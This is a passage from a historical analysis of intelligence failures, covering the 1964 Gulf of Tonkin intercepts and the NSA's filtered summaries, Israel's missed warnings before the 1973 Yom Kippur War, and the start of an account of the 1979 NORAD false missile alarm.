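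Intercepts had given the *Maddox* time to prepare before three torpedo boats closed in at about three that afternoon. The ship fired three warning rounds and then fought the boats off with the help of Navy jets. One bullet hit the ship, and four Vietnamese sailors died. American stations had also intercepted an order from naval headquarters in Haiphong not to fight by day, which suggested that Hanoi had lost control of its boats. Robert McNamara, still the defence secretary, thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. The intercepted order gave Johnson a reason for restraint, and he sent a protest but did not retaliate.

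On 3 August the *Maddox* returned with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, and the commandos raided again that night. The North Vietnamese were still looking for their damaged boats, and analysts at Phu Bai misread the search as attackers gathering.

The Marines at Phu Bai made a similar mistake the next day. At 7:15 a.m. in Washington, early evening in the Gulf, they sent a "Critic", the most urgent kind of intelligence alert, about a possible operation against the destroyers. A follow-up 25 minutes later named three boats with orders to "make ready for military operations". The intercepted order mentioned no target, and the Marines had caught only the first part of the message. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or a voyage. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, did not know that the Marines had inferred the target. He headed out to sea expecting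 an attack.

McNamara told Johnson of the alert at 9:12. At 9:55, a few minutes before the Pentagon heard that the ships were under attack, McNamara told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the president was very concerned about what further retaliatory steps to take, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964).

According to Hanyok, the destroyers opened fire at about 10:40. For nearly two hours they swerved in the dark while contacts appeared on their radar and vanished. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds, and the ships dodged more than two dozen supposed torpedoes. Herrick and his officers eventually realised that the sonar was picking up turbulence from the ships' own propellers, reflected off the rudders in each sharp turn. The pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats.

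At 1:27 p.m. Herrick reported that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful". He blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. Johnson was then at a lunch with McNamara, Rusk and other advisers that lasted until about 2:50. Lawrence Levinson's *Chronology of Events, Tuesday, August 4 and Wednesday, August 5, 1964* (1964), a Pentagon document compiled three weeks later, places Johnson's agreement to a "firm, swift retaliatory strike" at this lunch. In the *Transcript of Telephone Conversations 4-5 August* (1964), Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, passes Herrick's doubts to General David Burchinal at the Pentagon at 1:59. Nine minutes later Sharp adds that he himself has no doubt there was a torpedo attack.

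At 3:33 the NSA issued a translation in which a North Vietnamese unit claimed to have shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". McNamara, still uneasy, asked Sharp at 4:08 whether there might have been no attack at all. Sharp answered that there was "a slight possibility" and advised him to hold the order until they had something definite. McNamara kept the preparations going, and at 4:47 he and the Joint Chiefs met to weigh the evidence. The Pentagon began transmitting the strike order to Sharp's headquarters two minutes later.

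Sharp telephoned at 5:23 to say he was now satisfied. The National Security Council met at 6:15, and by 6:38 its members and the president had approved the plan. Sharp's headquarters had told the carrier *Constellation* to wait for a further signal, which it received at 7:50. The first aircraft took off at 10:43 p.m., when it was mid-morning on 5 August in the Gulf, and attacked naval bases and an oil depot. A few days later Johnson said that the sailors had just been "shooting at flying fish".

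### Two messages, one translation

The translation of 3:33 came from two radio messages that the Navy's listening post at San Miguel, in the Philippines, had intercepted four minutes apart. In the first, the North Vietnamese reported that they had shot at two planes, damaged at least one and "sacrificed two comrades". The second said that people had seen enemy aircraft fall into the sea and that an enemy vessel was perhaps damaged. San Miguel issued these as separate reports, but NSA headquarters appears to have joined them into one.

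Hanyok thinks the second message does describe that evening. North Vietnamese sailors or coast-watchers probably saw American flares and star shells falling beyond the horizon and took them for burning aircraft. The first message fits the battle of 2 August, after which the North Vietnamese claimed to have shot down two aircraft and had dead and wounded to report. It also came too early to be a report on the night's fighting. A radio operator had logged it for transmission about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, but someone first had to write it, encrypt it by hand and probably relay it through another station, so the original text may well have been written before the shooting began.

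The NSA's version also replaced the comrades with ships. The Vietnamese for "comrade" is *dong chi* and the word for a boat is *tau*, which North Vietnamese operators usually shortened to "T", as in the names of their boats. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that "our experts" had told him the phrase meant either two boats or two men. In his later defence of the article, *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), Hanyok calls this explanation wrong because *dong chi* can't reasonably be read as "boat". He could not find the decrypted Vietnamese text, so nobody can now check what the translators read.

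Those translators worked shifts of twelve to sixteen hours in an improvised watch centre of perhaps fewer than ten people. Some of the linguists had left language school only a year or two earlier. One of them recalled that the difficulty was deciding whether the message related to that night's fighting. They made what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss", and linked the message to the fighting because the time of interception matched the time of the battle.

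The evidence was circular, because the analysts linked the message to 4 August on the basis of the Navy's reports of a battle that night, and officials then took the message as proof of the battle. The translation did not mention the coin toss, and nobody pointed out how early the message had been logged. It reached Washington about three hours after the shooting stopped, so it looked like a report on the outcome.

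McNamara and the Joint Chiefs listed five reasons for believing that the attack had happened: the *Turner Joy* had been lit up by a searchlight and fired on, one of the destroyers had seen cockpit lights, a North Vietnamese patrol boat had shot at two American aircraft, the North Vietnamese had announced the loss of two boats, and Sharp had concluded that an attack had taken place. The claims about the aircraft and the two lost boats both came from the NSA's translation, and Sharp relied on it too. When he told Burchinal at 5:23 that he was satisfied, he said that the intercept "pins it down better than anything so far", though he also had new reports from the *Turner Joy*. The Chiefs therefore counted as separate as many as three reasons that rested at least partly on the same translation.

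### What Washington could have known before the order

The NSA based its official account of the incidents on 15 published intelligence reports, but Hanyok found 122 relevant ones. He estimated that the agency kept nearly 90% of the signals intelligence about 4 August out of the summaries it wrote afterward and a chronology it finished in October. That chronology used six of the 59 reports bearing on the supposed attack, the only six that could be read as evidence of hostile intent.

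These figures include translations made after Johnson ordered the strikes, so they do not measure what he was missing at the time. The NSA did not ask its field stations for everything they had until 7 August, and many of the translations date from after that request. One, issued on 8 August, shows that during the supposed battle the North Vietnamese were relaying a position for the destroyers that was off by about 80 nautical miles. Another intercept, a North Vietnamese review of the recent fighting, covers 2 and 5 August and mentions nothing on the 4th. The NSA translated it on 6 August, after the strikes.

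A smaller set of reports did exist before Johnson gave his approval at 6:38 p.m.

| Issued on 4 August (Washington time) | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 7:15 and 7:40 a.m. | Phu Bai | Three boats preparing for "military operations", possibly against the destroyers |
| 10:40 a.m. | Phu Bai | Two damaged torpedo boats about to be towed to port, including one named in the alert |
| 12:32 p.m. | San Miguel | Enemy aircraft seen falling into the sea, enemy vessel perhaps damaged |
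| 12:46 p.m. | San Miguel | Two planes shot at, "two comrades" sacrificed |
| 2:20 p.m. | Phu Bai | Damaged boats under tow and sharing fuel |
| 2:38 p.m. | San Miguel | The order behind the morning alert, read as an instruction to refuel a boat |
| 3:33 p.m. | NSA headquarters | Two planes shot down, "two ships" sacrificed |

Hanyok put the last of these, the translation, at 2:33, during Johnson's lunch, because he converted Greenwich time as if Washington were on standard time. Washington was on daylight time, so the translation appeared at 3:33, about 40 minutes after the lunch at which Johnson agreed to strike, and cannot have prompted his decision. The intercepts that could have prompted it were Phu Bai's alert and, to a lesser extent, San Miguel's 12:32 report. Burchinal seems to have passed San Miguel's report to McNamara by telephone at 1:24, when he mentioned a "somewhat garbled"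 intercept about a damaged boat and a falling plane.

The 10:40 a.m. report did the most to undermine the case for an attack. It came out almost as the destroyers opened fire, eight hours before Johnson's approval. Phu Bai's analysts commented in it that one of the boats in their original alert would apparently not take part in any military operations. The NSA neither withdrew the alert nor warned its readers about it.

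San Miguel had intercepted the same order as Phu Bai but interpreted it as referring only to refuelling. Because refuelling is not urgent, the station sent its version two priority levels below a Critic and did not issue it until more than seven hours after the alarm, as the president's lunch was ending on 4 August. Any system that sends warnings of danger through the fastest channel will tend to deliver the frightening interpretation first. This is a sensible rule for protecting ships, but it also affects when a president learns of a harmless interpretation.

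The missing radio traffic may have been the best evidence that no attack took place on 4 August. On 2 August the Americans had intercepted orders to the boats, reports tracking the *Maddox* and messages sent during the fighting. On 4 August they intercepted no attack orders, no new position reports and no radar signals from attacking boats, although boats searching at night, in heavy swells and more than 100 miles out, would have needed radar. A table of reports cannot show this absence, because a listening post does not issue a report each time it hears nothing, so someone at headquarters had to notice it and write it down. The NSA never addressed it in any of its reports on the incident.

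### The summaries written afterwards

The NSA issued its first summary at about 9:30 p.m., after Johnson's approval but more than an hour before the first aircraft took off. Its writers admitted that the boats named in the morning alert did not seem to have been involved, and suggested that the attackers had come from another base, Quang Khe. The only boats known to be stationed there carried no torpedoes, and Hanyok calculates that they could not have reached the scene in time even at full speed.

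The third summary, dated 6 August, began by stating that North Vietnamese communications "demonstrate irrefutably" a planned attack. Its evidence included the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy". Khoai was probably the commander of the torpedo boat squadron. In the original message, sent hours after the supposed battle, headquarters was telling a boat what to do "when" it met the enemy. The first summary had included a similar fragment about two "bombers" that had apparently shadowed the destroyers. In the original report, a North Vietnamese merchant ship described two propeller planes, probably American, coming to look at the merchant ship itself.

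According to a Defense Intelligence Agency representative, McNamara found the third summary insufficient for his purposes. When the NSA's staff looked for more, they found they had no intercepts from the period leading up to the attack, which led to the request to the field stations. The intercept operators on the *Maddox* replied that they had nothing to prove an attack.

These omissions came too late to affect the order to strike, but they did affect later Senate inquiries. The NSA used the October chronology to answer those inquiries in 1968 and 1975, so the senators trying to establish what had happened worked from the same six reports.

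### Giles's objections and Hanyok's reply

Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy and records, answered Hanyok in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He agreed that no attack took place but denied that the agency had skewed or withheld anything. On its *Gulf of Tonkin* release page, the NSA itself says it does not intend to prove or disprove any particular set of conclusions.

Giles's most important argument is that the intercepts did not cause the strikes. He quotes McNamara telling a Senate committee in 1968 that they were "not the deciding factor" but had justified the decision. Hanyok found that Senator Stuart Symington had said this to help McNamara out of a difficult line of questioning, but McNamara agreed with it. He had just called the intercepts "one of the major factors" and added that he would have reached the same conclusion without them.

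McNamara was defending his own record in 1968, so the events of the afternoon are a better guide than his testimony. They partly support Giles. Johnson had agreed to retaliate before the translation existed, he faced an election against the hawkish Barry Goldwater, and his officials had drafted a resolution on Southeast Asia in June. At 4:40, before citing the translation, Sharp had reports of lights and gunfire and told Burchinal that the attack "looks fairly certain". The strike might well have gone ahead without the translation, perhaps a few hours later. But Sharp had also said that they were not to go until they were confident, and much of that confidence came from the translation. If the NSA had instead told him that the suspected boats were under tow and that the message probably concerned 2 August, he would have had only a handful of disputed sightings and Herrick's request for a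 proper evaluation.

Giles has the better case on who received the intercepts. He points out that the NSA sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and quotes an NSA manager who recalled that "the folks downtown" received all the intercepts because they wanted to do their own analysis. Hanyok's claim that officials received only the signals intelligence that supported the claim of an attack is too strong, and some of his own evidence contradicts it. He believes San Miguel's "comrades" report was circulating in Washington that afternoon, and in his reply he argues that it contributed to Sharp's doubts. Neither man shows whether McNamara or Johnson saw the report about the towed boats.

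Giles also argues that the NSA was open about its uncertainty, since Johnson knew "comrades" had two possible meanings. Hanyok answers that Johnson heard a false explanation of a mistranslation, which concealed that two American stations had produced conflicting versions. Giles adds that Pentagon chronologies from late August mention the ambiguity. Hanyok found only one from that period, Levinson's, and it does not contain "comrades". In a footnote, however, he concedes that a chronology of 10 August has "possibly two boats" beside the phrase, so some Pentagon staff evidently knew of the problem within a week.

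Giles is also right that missing intercepts cannot prove the absence of an attack. But a real attack by the same navy two days earlier had produced plenty of traffic, so the lack of intercepts was still strong evidence against a second one. His defence of the October chronology as an internal history is weaker, because Hanyok produced a memorandum showing that the NSA had proposed it as a joint post-mortem with the Defense Intelligence Agency. Giles suggests that routine destruction of raw intercepts explains the missing Vietnamese text. Hanyok replies that the lost papers include a numbered translation and supplements to published reports, which the agency normally kept. That makes the loss suspicious, but does not show that anyone destroyed them on purpose.

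### Filtering without a plot

Hanyok calls the selection of intercepts deliberate, "an active effort to make SIGINT [signals intelligence] fit the claim". Fatigue and inexperience may explain the bad translation, but in his view they cannot explain a chronology finished two months later. He found no conspiracy, forged intercepts or order to mislead the president. The NSA staff he cites insisted that they had not bent to pressure from the administration, and he accepts this. He thinks the people in the crisis centre mostly believed the Navy and rationalised away whatever contradicted it.

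A belief of this kind can filter evidence as effectively as an adviser who forwards only four reports out of ten. Once the staff assumed the attack had happened, they no longer treated a report of boats under tow as evidence against it. Instead, they asked which other boats had attacked and proposed boats from Quang Khe. An intercept about salvage seemed irrelevant to a summary of the battle, so it was natural to leave it out. Readers of the summary then saw signals intelligence that matched the Navy's account and took it as independent confirmation, although the staff had selected the intercepts on the assumption that the Navy's claim was true.

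The agency's organisation made this worse. The analysts in the watch centre tended to doubt the translation, while their mid-level managers tended to be sure the attack had happened. Managers and liaison staff briefed the Pentagon, and they apparently either did not mention the doubts or gave them little emphasis. The NSA's director was out of town, and its other leaders mostly did not get involved.

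Doubters outside the agency also kept quiet. Ray Cline, the CIA official who had telephoned Bundy about the Cuban missiles two years earlier, recalled that his staff thought the Navy's reports were wrong but had instructions to give only the facts, without commenting on the quality of the evidence. He said of Johnson, "He did not like to deal with uncertainties." Cline said this after the war had discredited the decision, when many officials had reason to remember having doubts. If he was right, though, Johnson was partly responsible for the filtering, because he had made clear what he did not want to hear.

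On 18 September two other destroyers in the Gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The military began planning another retaliatory strike, but this time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search for wreckage the next morning, which found no debris or oil. The NSA also corrected an alert from San Miguel about a further attack, noting that the intercept could equally refer to an operation against South Vietnamese raiders. Johnson did not retaliate. Better intelligence may not have been the only reason, since he already had the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, but his officials had waited for daylight, as Herrick had wanted them to do in August.

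## Israel, October 1973: one agency's estimate and a warning system left off

At about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai Peninsula and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from them in 1967. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and Israel had started to call up most of its army only that morning. On the Golan, 177 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones. Israel eventually drove both armies back, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died.

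Israeli officials made the opposite mistake from American officials in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis, who had believed in an attack that never took place. The Israelis knew that Egypt and Syria were massing troops, but their intelligence chief kept telling them that war was unlikely, and they thought a secret listening system would warn them if he was wrong.

### One agency, one assumption

Only military intelligence employed analysts to judge what Israel's neighbours would do. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran spies and passed on their reports, but it had no authority to challenge the military's estimate, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. After the war the government appointed a commission of inquiry under the chief justice, Shimon Agranat. One of its members asked the Mossad's director, Zvi Zamir, whether his service had seriously discussed the possibility of war. Zamir replied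 that it "was not a forum for assessments", Ginsburg reports in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told the commission that he had never heard an estimate that disputed the one from the head of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira.

Zeira's analysts interpreted Egyptian moves using an assumption that Israelis later called "the conception". According to CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), the assumption was that Egypt would not start a war until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, and that Syria would not start one without Egypt. It had a good source in Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser who was spying for the Mossad. Marwan had reported that President Anwar Sadat wanted long-range bombers to hit Israeli airfields and Scud missiles to deter raids on Cairo.

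Then Sadat changed his plan. After April 1973, according to Brookings, Marwan told the Mossad that Sadat now thought his Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could protect an army that crossed the Suez Canal and advanced only five miles. In August the Soviet Union also delivered Scuds, though Marwan said in October that they were not yet fully operational. The analysts' assumption rested largely on Marwan's earlier reports, and they kept it after he had told the Mossad that it was out of date.

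A false alarm in the spring helped the assumption survive. Marwan had warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army, while Zeira insisted that war was very unlikely. No attack came. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) says that neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge Zeira after that. It adds that Sadat had intended to attack in May but postponed because his Syrian ally, Hafez al-Assad, needed time to absorb new Soviet weapons. Zeira's forecast was therefore poor evidence for the assumption behind it, since that assumption was not why Egypt held back.

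### "Low probability", from Monday to Saturday

Elazar, the chief of staff, said that reservists made up 75% of the army and that calling them all up took 24 hours. Planners counted on at least two days' warning, and in 1972 military intelligence had promised in writing that five or six days was much more likely. Zeira, the head of military intelligence, could neither order nor forbid a call-up, but as long as he rated the likelihood of war as low, nobody else saw a reason to order one.

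On Monday 1 October, Egypt began a large exercise along the Suez Canal, which served as cover for the attack. King Hussein of Jordan had already flown secretly to Israel on 25 September to tell the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack, and on 30 September the CIA passed on more detail from him. Zusia Keniezer, who ran military intelligence's Jordan desk, concluded that war with Egypt and Syria was coming. His superior, Aryeh Shalev, called him an alarmist.

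Shalev briefed Meir and a few ministers on Wednesday in place of Zeira, who was ill. Nobody had invited the Mossad's director. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. Shalev said the buildup was probably because Syria feared an Israeli attack after losing 13 aircraft in an air battle in September. He reminded Meir that his service had been right in May, and he again rated the risk of war as low. She shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down. The full cabinet was not due to meet until Sunday 7 October.

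At a larger security meeting on Thursday, officials heard the same estimate and ordered no mobilisation. That night, reports came in that Soviet aircraft were evacuating the families of Soviet advisers from Egypt and Syria. On Friday, Zeira told the General Staff that he did not know the reason for the evacuation and that most Soviet ships had also left Alexandria. According to the minutes in Ynet's *How Israel's generals were taken by 'complete surprise' in 1973*, he still rated the likelihood of war as "low and even lower than low", but admitted there were more question marks than the day before.

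Elazar agreed with him, but in much weaker terms. He said war was less likely than no war, which covers any chance below 50%, while "lower than low" suggests a few per cent at most. Nobody at the meeting seems to have noticed the gap or asked for a number, just as nobody had asked what a "fair chance" meant before the Bay of Pigs. Elazar also pointed out that they had no proof that the enemy was not ready to attack. He put the regular forces on higher alert but did not call up the reserves, because he expected a warning before any attack.

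Even an accurate estimate that the probability of war was "low" would not have settled whether to call up the reserves, because that also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If being caught without reserves would do twenty times as much harm as an unnecessary call-up, any chance of war above about 5% justifies calling them up. If it would do only twice as much harm, the threshold is about 33%. Israel's leaders believed that the regular army could hold off an attack until the reserves arrived, which made waiting seem less dangerous. A needless call-up seemed damaging, with an election due at the end of the month. Oren (2022) argues in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* that the leaders would have acted even on a low estimate if they had been more pessimistic about the balance of forces.

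At 3:50 on Saturday morning, Meir's military secretary woke her with a message from Zamir. Marwan had told him in London that there was a 99% chance Egypt and Syria would attack that day. At 8:05 she met her advisers. According to the Israel State Archives' *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014), Dayan wanted to call up only two divisions and the air force's reserves. In the translated minutes published by CIE, Dayan proposed calling up 50,000 to 60,000 men and Elazar proposed 200,000. Zeira still doubted that Sadat would attack. Meir sided with Elazar because she wanted to be in the best possible position if war came. They expected the attack at six that evening, but it began about four hours earlier.

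### The alarm that nobody had switched on

Israel's leaders had another reason for waiting until Saturday. Israel had planted listening devices on the Egyptian side of the canal. Officials called them the "special means of collection" or the "insurance policy". Most details remain secret. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* cites the American journalist Howard Blum, who describes battery-powered devices attached to telephone and cable lines buried outside Cairo. A radio signal switched them on, and operators in Israel could then hear telephone calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. In 1972 Yoel Ben Porat, the commander of the signals intelligence unit, promised Meir a timely warning. In May 1973 the devices supplied evidence that the Egyptians were only holding a drill, and officials became confident that they would have at least 48 hours'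 notice of a real attack.

Military intelligence had good reasons not to run the devices all the time. Their batteries ran down quickly, and replacing them meant sending commandos into Egypt. An enemy who discovered a device could remove it or feed it false information. After the Egyptians apparently found other Israeli equipment that summer, military intelligence used the devices only for short tests every few weeks, and only Zeira could authorise switching them on.

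Menachem Digli, who ran the collection department of military intelligence, asked Zeira to turn the warning system on two or three times a day from Sunday 30 September to Thursday 4 October. Digli told the commission that he had not expected war either, but thought the situation unusual enough to justify using everything they had. Zeira refused. Uri Naaman, then a young intelligence officer, recalls that Zeira shouted at Digli to stop behaving like a punk.

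At a meeting on Friday morning, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira replied, "Totally quiet."

Whether the devices were running when Dayan asked is still disputed. Yossi Langotsky, whose unit operated them, says that Zeira had allowed only a technical check on Thursday night, and that it ended at least three hours before Dayan's question. Zeira told Israel Hayom that he had a document from the operator showing that they ran for more than nine hours, until 11 a.m. on Friday, and picked up nothing significant. If so, his answer was literally true. But even by Zeira's account, the devices had been off for most of the week, which Dayan did not know.

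Dayan told the commission that he had been certain the devices were on, and that this was largely why he believed Egypt could not prepare for war unnoticed. Elazar testified that he learned only after the war that they had been off. Digli and Ben Porat both said Elazar had told them that he asked Zeira whether all the sources were in use and that Zeira said yes. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, answered "I am shocked, not surprised" when a member of the commission told him there was evidence the devices had been off.

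Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports Zeira's testimony. He denied that his answer to Dayan had referred to the devices. He said he had a duty to report only to Elazar and was not responsible for what the prime minister or defence minister knew. He had not told Elazar either, because he did not usually "pass the buck to the higher echelons".

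His rule was to switch the devices on in "a situation of uncertainty". He said he had felt uncertain only twice before the war, around 30 September and on the night of 4 October. In between, he had no doubt that he was looking at an exercise. He also testified that the devices were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. But under his rule, he would use them only when he already suspected that the analysts were wrong, so the more confident he was in a mistaken estimate, the less likely he was to discover the mistake.

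The system's silence made the estimate look more reliable than it was to people who thought the system was on. Suppose that Dayan put the chance of an attack at 20% before asking about the lines, and that working devices would pick up signs of a coming attack four times out of five and never give a false alarm. Silence from working devices should then lower his estimate to about 5%. If the devices are off, they are silent whether or not an attack is coming, so his estimate should stay at 20%. If he thinks they are equally likely to be on or off, it should fall to 13%. In the Gulf of Tonkin, the lack of North Vietnamese radio traffic was good evidence because American stations were listening and had picked up a lot of traffic two days earlier. In Israel, relying on silence risked an error of omission, which Dayan could have avoided by asking when the devices had last been on.

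Nobody knows what the warning system would have picked up if Zeira had agreed on Monday to turn it on. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for collecting signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, thinks it would have added nothing important, and that Zeira had enough warnings without it. The historian Yigal Kipnis says the Egyptians knew Israel was listening and sent the final order to attack by hand, in envelopes. Egypt also kept the plan so secret that few people could have discussed it on the telephone. According to Brookings, 95% of the 4,000 captured soldiers Israel questioned said they had learned of the war on the morning it began, and only four of 18 colonels had known two days earlier.

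Naaman says that when Zeira allowed full use of the devices, hours before the attack, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for war, but Zeira told the commission that they gave no indication until the fighting started. If working devices would have detected an attack only one time in ten, hearing nothing from them should have lowered Dayan's 20% estimate only to about 18%. In that case, Israel's leaders would have been wrong to rely on the devices even if they had been on all week.

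### A message held overnight

At 4:45 on Friday afternoon, about 21 hours before the attack, military intelligence received a message that explained the Soviet evacuation. In *Declassified*, Gross gives the text, which the Defence Ministry released in 2020 without the names of the sender and recipient. According to the message, Syria was expelling the Soviet experts and had told them it was doing so because Egypt and Syria intended to go to war with Israel. Military intelligence did not distribute a report based on the message until 6:35 the next morning, almost 14 hours later. By then Meir had known of Marwan's warning for nearly three hours.

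The evidence that Zeira caused the delay is second-hand. The officer who received the message recalled the head of his shift telling him that Zeira had ordered them to hold it. Zeira told the commission that he did not remember doing so, but that he might have thought the message added nothing to the existing estimate and hoped for a better message shortly. But he had told the General Staff that morning that he didn't know why the Soviets were leaving, so an explanation would have added a good deal.

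Immediate delivery could not have put the whole army in place before the attack. Elazar's figure for a full call-up was 24 hours, so if Meir had ordered one at seven on Friday evening, the reservists would have been ready at about seven on Saturday evening, five hours into the war. He expected the men called up on Saturday to be ready on Sunday morning or at noon. The extra half-day or so would have mattered most on the Golan, where the main Syrian force broke through during Saturday night and the following morning.

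It is less certain that she would have given that order. The message reported what the Syrians had told the Soviets, and Zeira would have been there to interpret it for her. Even with a much more specific warning from a trusted spy on Saturday morning, Dayan still wanted to call up less than a third of the men Elazar asked for. The message would probably have led to a late-night argument and perhaps a partial call-up.

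Another warning had arrived early enough for a full mobilisation. According to Brookings, Marwan contacted the Mossad's London station at 2:30 on Friday morning, Israeli time, and used a code word for war. That was more than 35 hours before the attack. But he had used the same code word in April, before the false alarm. Zamir flew to London to hear the details, and 25 hours passed before he telephoned the warning home.

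### Who misled whom

The Agranat Commission held the military responsible, above all Zeira but also Elazar, and both men lost their posts. It commended Meir for her conduct before the war and found that Dayan had done what his office required. Many Israelis were outraged that the politicians had escaped blame, and Meir resigned soon afterwards. Military intelligence later gained a unit to argue against accepted estimates, though Hamas still took Israel by surprise in October 2023.

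In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at Haifa University, calls the confusion over whether the listening devices were switched on the "missing link" between the wealth of information Israel had and its decision not to mobilise. He believes that Zeira knew his superiors were mistaken and deliberately did not correct them, but he is less sure why. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) quotes him calling Zeira's behaviour a mystery that is unlikely to be fully solved, and mentions a psychological study suggesting that Zeira had little tolerance for ambiguity.

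Zeira admitted to the commission that he had refused Digli's requests and had not told Elazar, so he almost certainly kept his superiors uninformed. The evidence that he lied to them is weaker, because it comes from men who had reason to shift the blame or from colleagues repeating what Elazar had told them. Still, Dayan, Elazar and Galili all described the same false belief, and Zeira did not correct it.

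The historian Adam Raz agrees that the devices were off and that Zeira misled Elazar, but he thinks Dayan knew. His book *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* argues that Dayan wanted any war to begin with an Arab attack, which the regular army would contain before settling on a new defensive line. This plan did not require knowing the hour of the attack. Meir and Elazar wanted to defeat the Egyptian army and use the victory to obtain peace agreements. On Raz's account, this is why they did not receive the information the devices might have supplied.

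Raz's theory fits Dayan's confidence in the regular army and his resistance to a large call-up on Saturday. It fits less well with Dayan's question to Zeira on Friday, which would have had to be an act, or with his near-collapse on 7 October, when he feared for Israel's survival. He may have nearly collapsed because he had misjudged his own plan. But a minister who overrated his army and trusted an intelligence chief who had once been his aide would have behaved in much the same way without any secret understanding between them.

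Other writers put more blame on beliefs that everyone at the top shared. Shai's *Golda Meir* (2020) notes that the analysts' assumptions became army doctrine because Elazar and Dayan endorsed them. Brookings describes a feedback loop in which politicians and analysts kept reinforcing each other's low opinion of Arab armies. Until his death in 2025, Zeira argued that judging the intentions of foreign leaders was the government's job. He said he had promised to warn only of preparations for war, and he had described those accurately. But his estimate of "lower than low" was a judgement about intentions, and he gave it with great confidence.

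Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, goes further and attributes Israel's failure to mobilise to political orders rather than to the estimate. In February 1973 Sadat's adviser Hafez Ismail secretly offered the American national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, a path to a peace agreement, which Meir rejected. In Kipnis's view, Israel's leaders understood that war was the likely alternative, and long before October they had ordered the army not to mobilise or strike first. He notes that Meir said "We were not surprised" when she addressed the public on the first evening of the war.

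In private, Meir said the opposite. When her secretary announced that the Syrians had opened fire, she answered, "So they did surprise us, after all", according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Her government had called up some reserves in the spring, against Zeira's advice, and on Saturday she ordered a mass call-up within hours of a warning she believed. This suggests that the estimate did keep her from calling up the reserves earlier, and that a different estimate on Wednesday or Thursday would probably have led her to do so.

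Kipnis's argument is better supported on the decision not to strike first. By Saturday morning, Meir no longer doubted that the attack was coming. Elazar said that morning that the Israeli air force could destroy Syria's by noon and that this would save many lives. Meir was tempted, but she refused because she expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support, and Kissinger had advised Israel never to let itself be accused of starting a war.

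## Warning computers and a ship's display, 1979 to 1988

In 1973 Israel's listening devices gave no warning while Zeira kept them switched off. The American missile warning system ran day and night, but it gave false warnings. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, was at the centre of the system and was then housed inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers processed reports from satellites and radars and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

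The warning computers had no formal authority. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) assured the secretary of state that they performed only a "burglar alarm function" and played no direct part in decisions to retaliate. But an alarm started a procedure, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) described in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* after investigating for the Senate. In a Missile Display Conference, the duty officers at four command posts compared their data by telephone. If they could not rule out a threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior officers and started measures to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president.

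In 1979 officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America, and in the first half of 1980 they held another 69. Four alarms in those 18 months reached the second stage, and no alarm had ever reached the third by the time of the senators' report. A land-based Soviet missile would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, and one launched from a submarine could arrive sooner.

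### A test attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion and says that software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* says the testers had meant to use an offline backup system.

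According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. Test scenarios are supposed to be realistic, so the officers could not dismiss this one by looking at the display alone.

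Officers dismissed the alarm by checking the sensors. Some satellites and radars also sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, bypassing NORAD's computers. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the result to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers noticed contradictions within a minute, and a Threat Assessment Conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it includes the time until NORAD's formal assessment.

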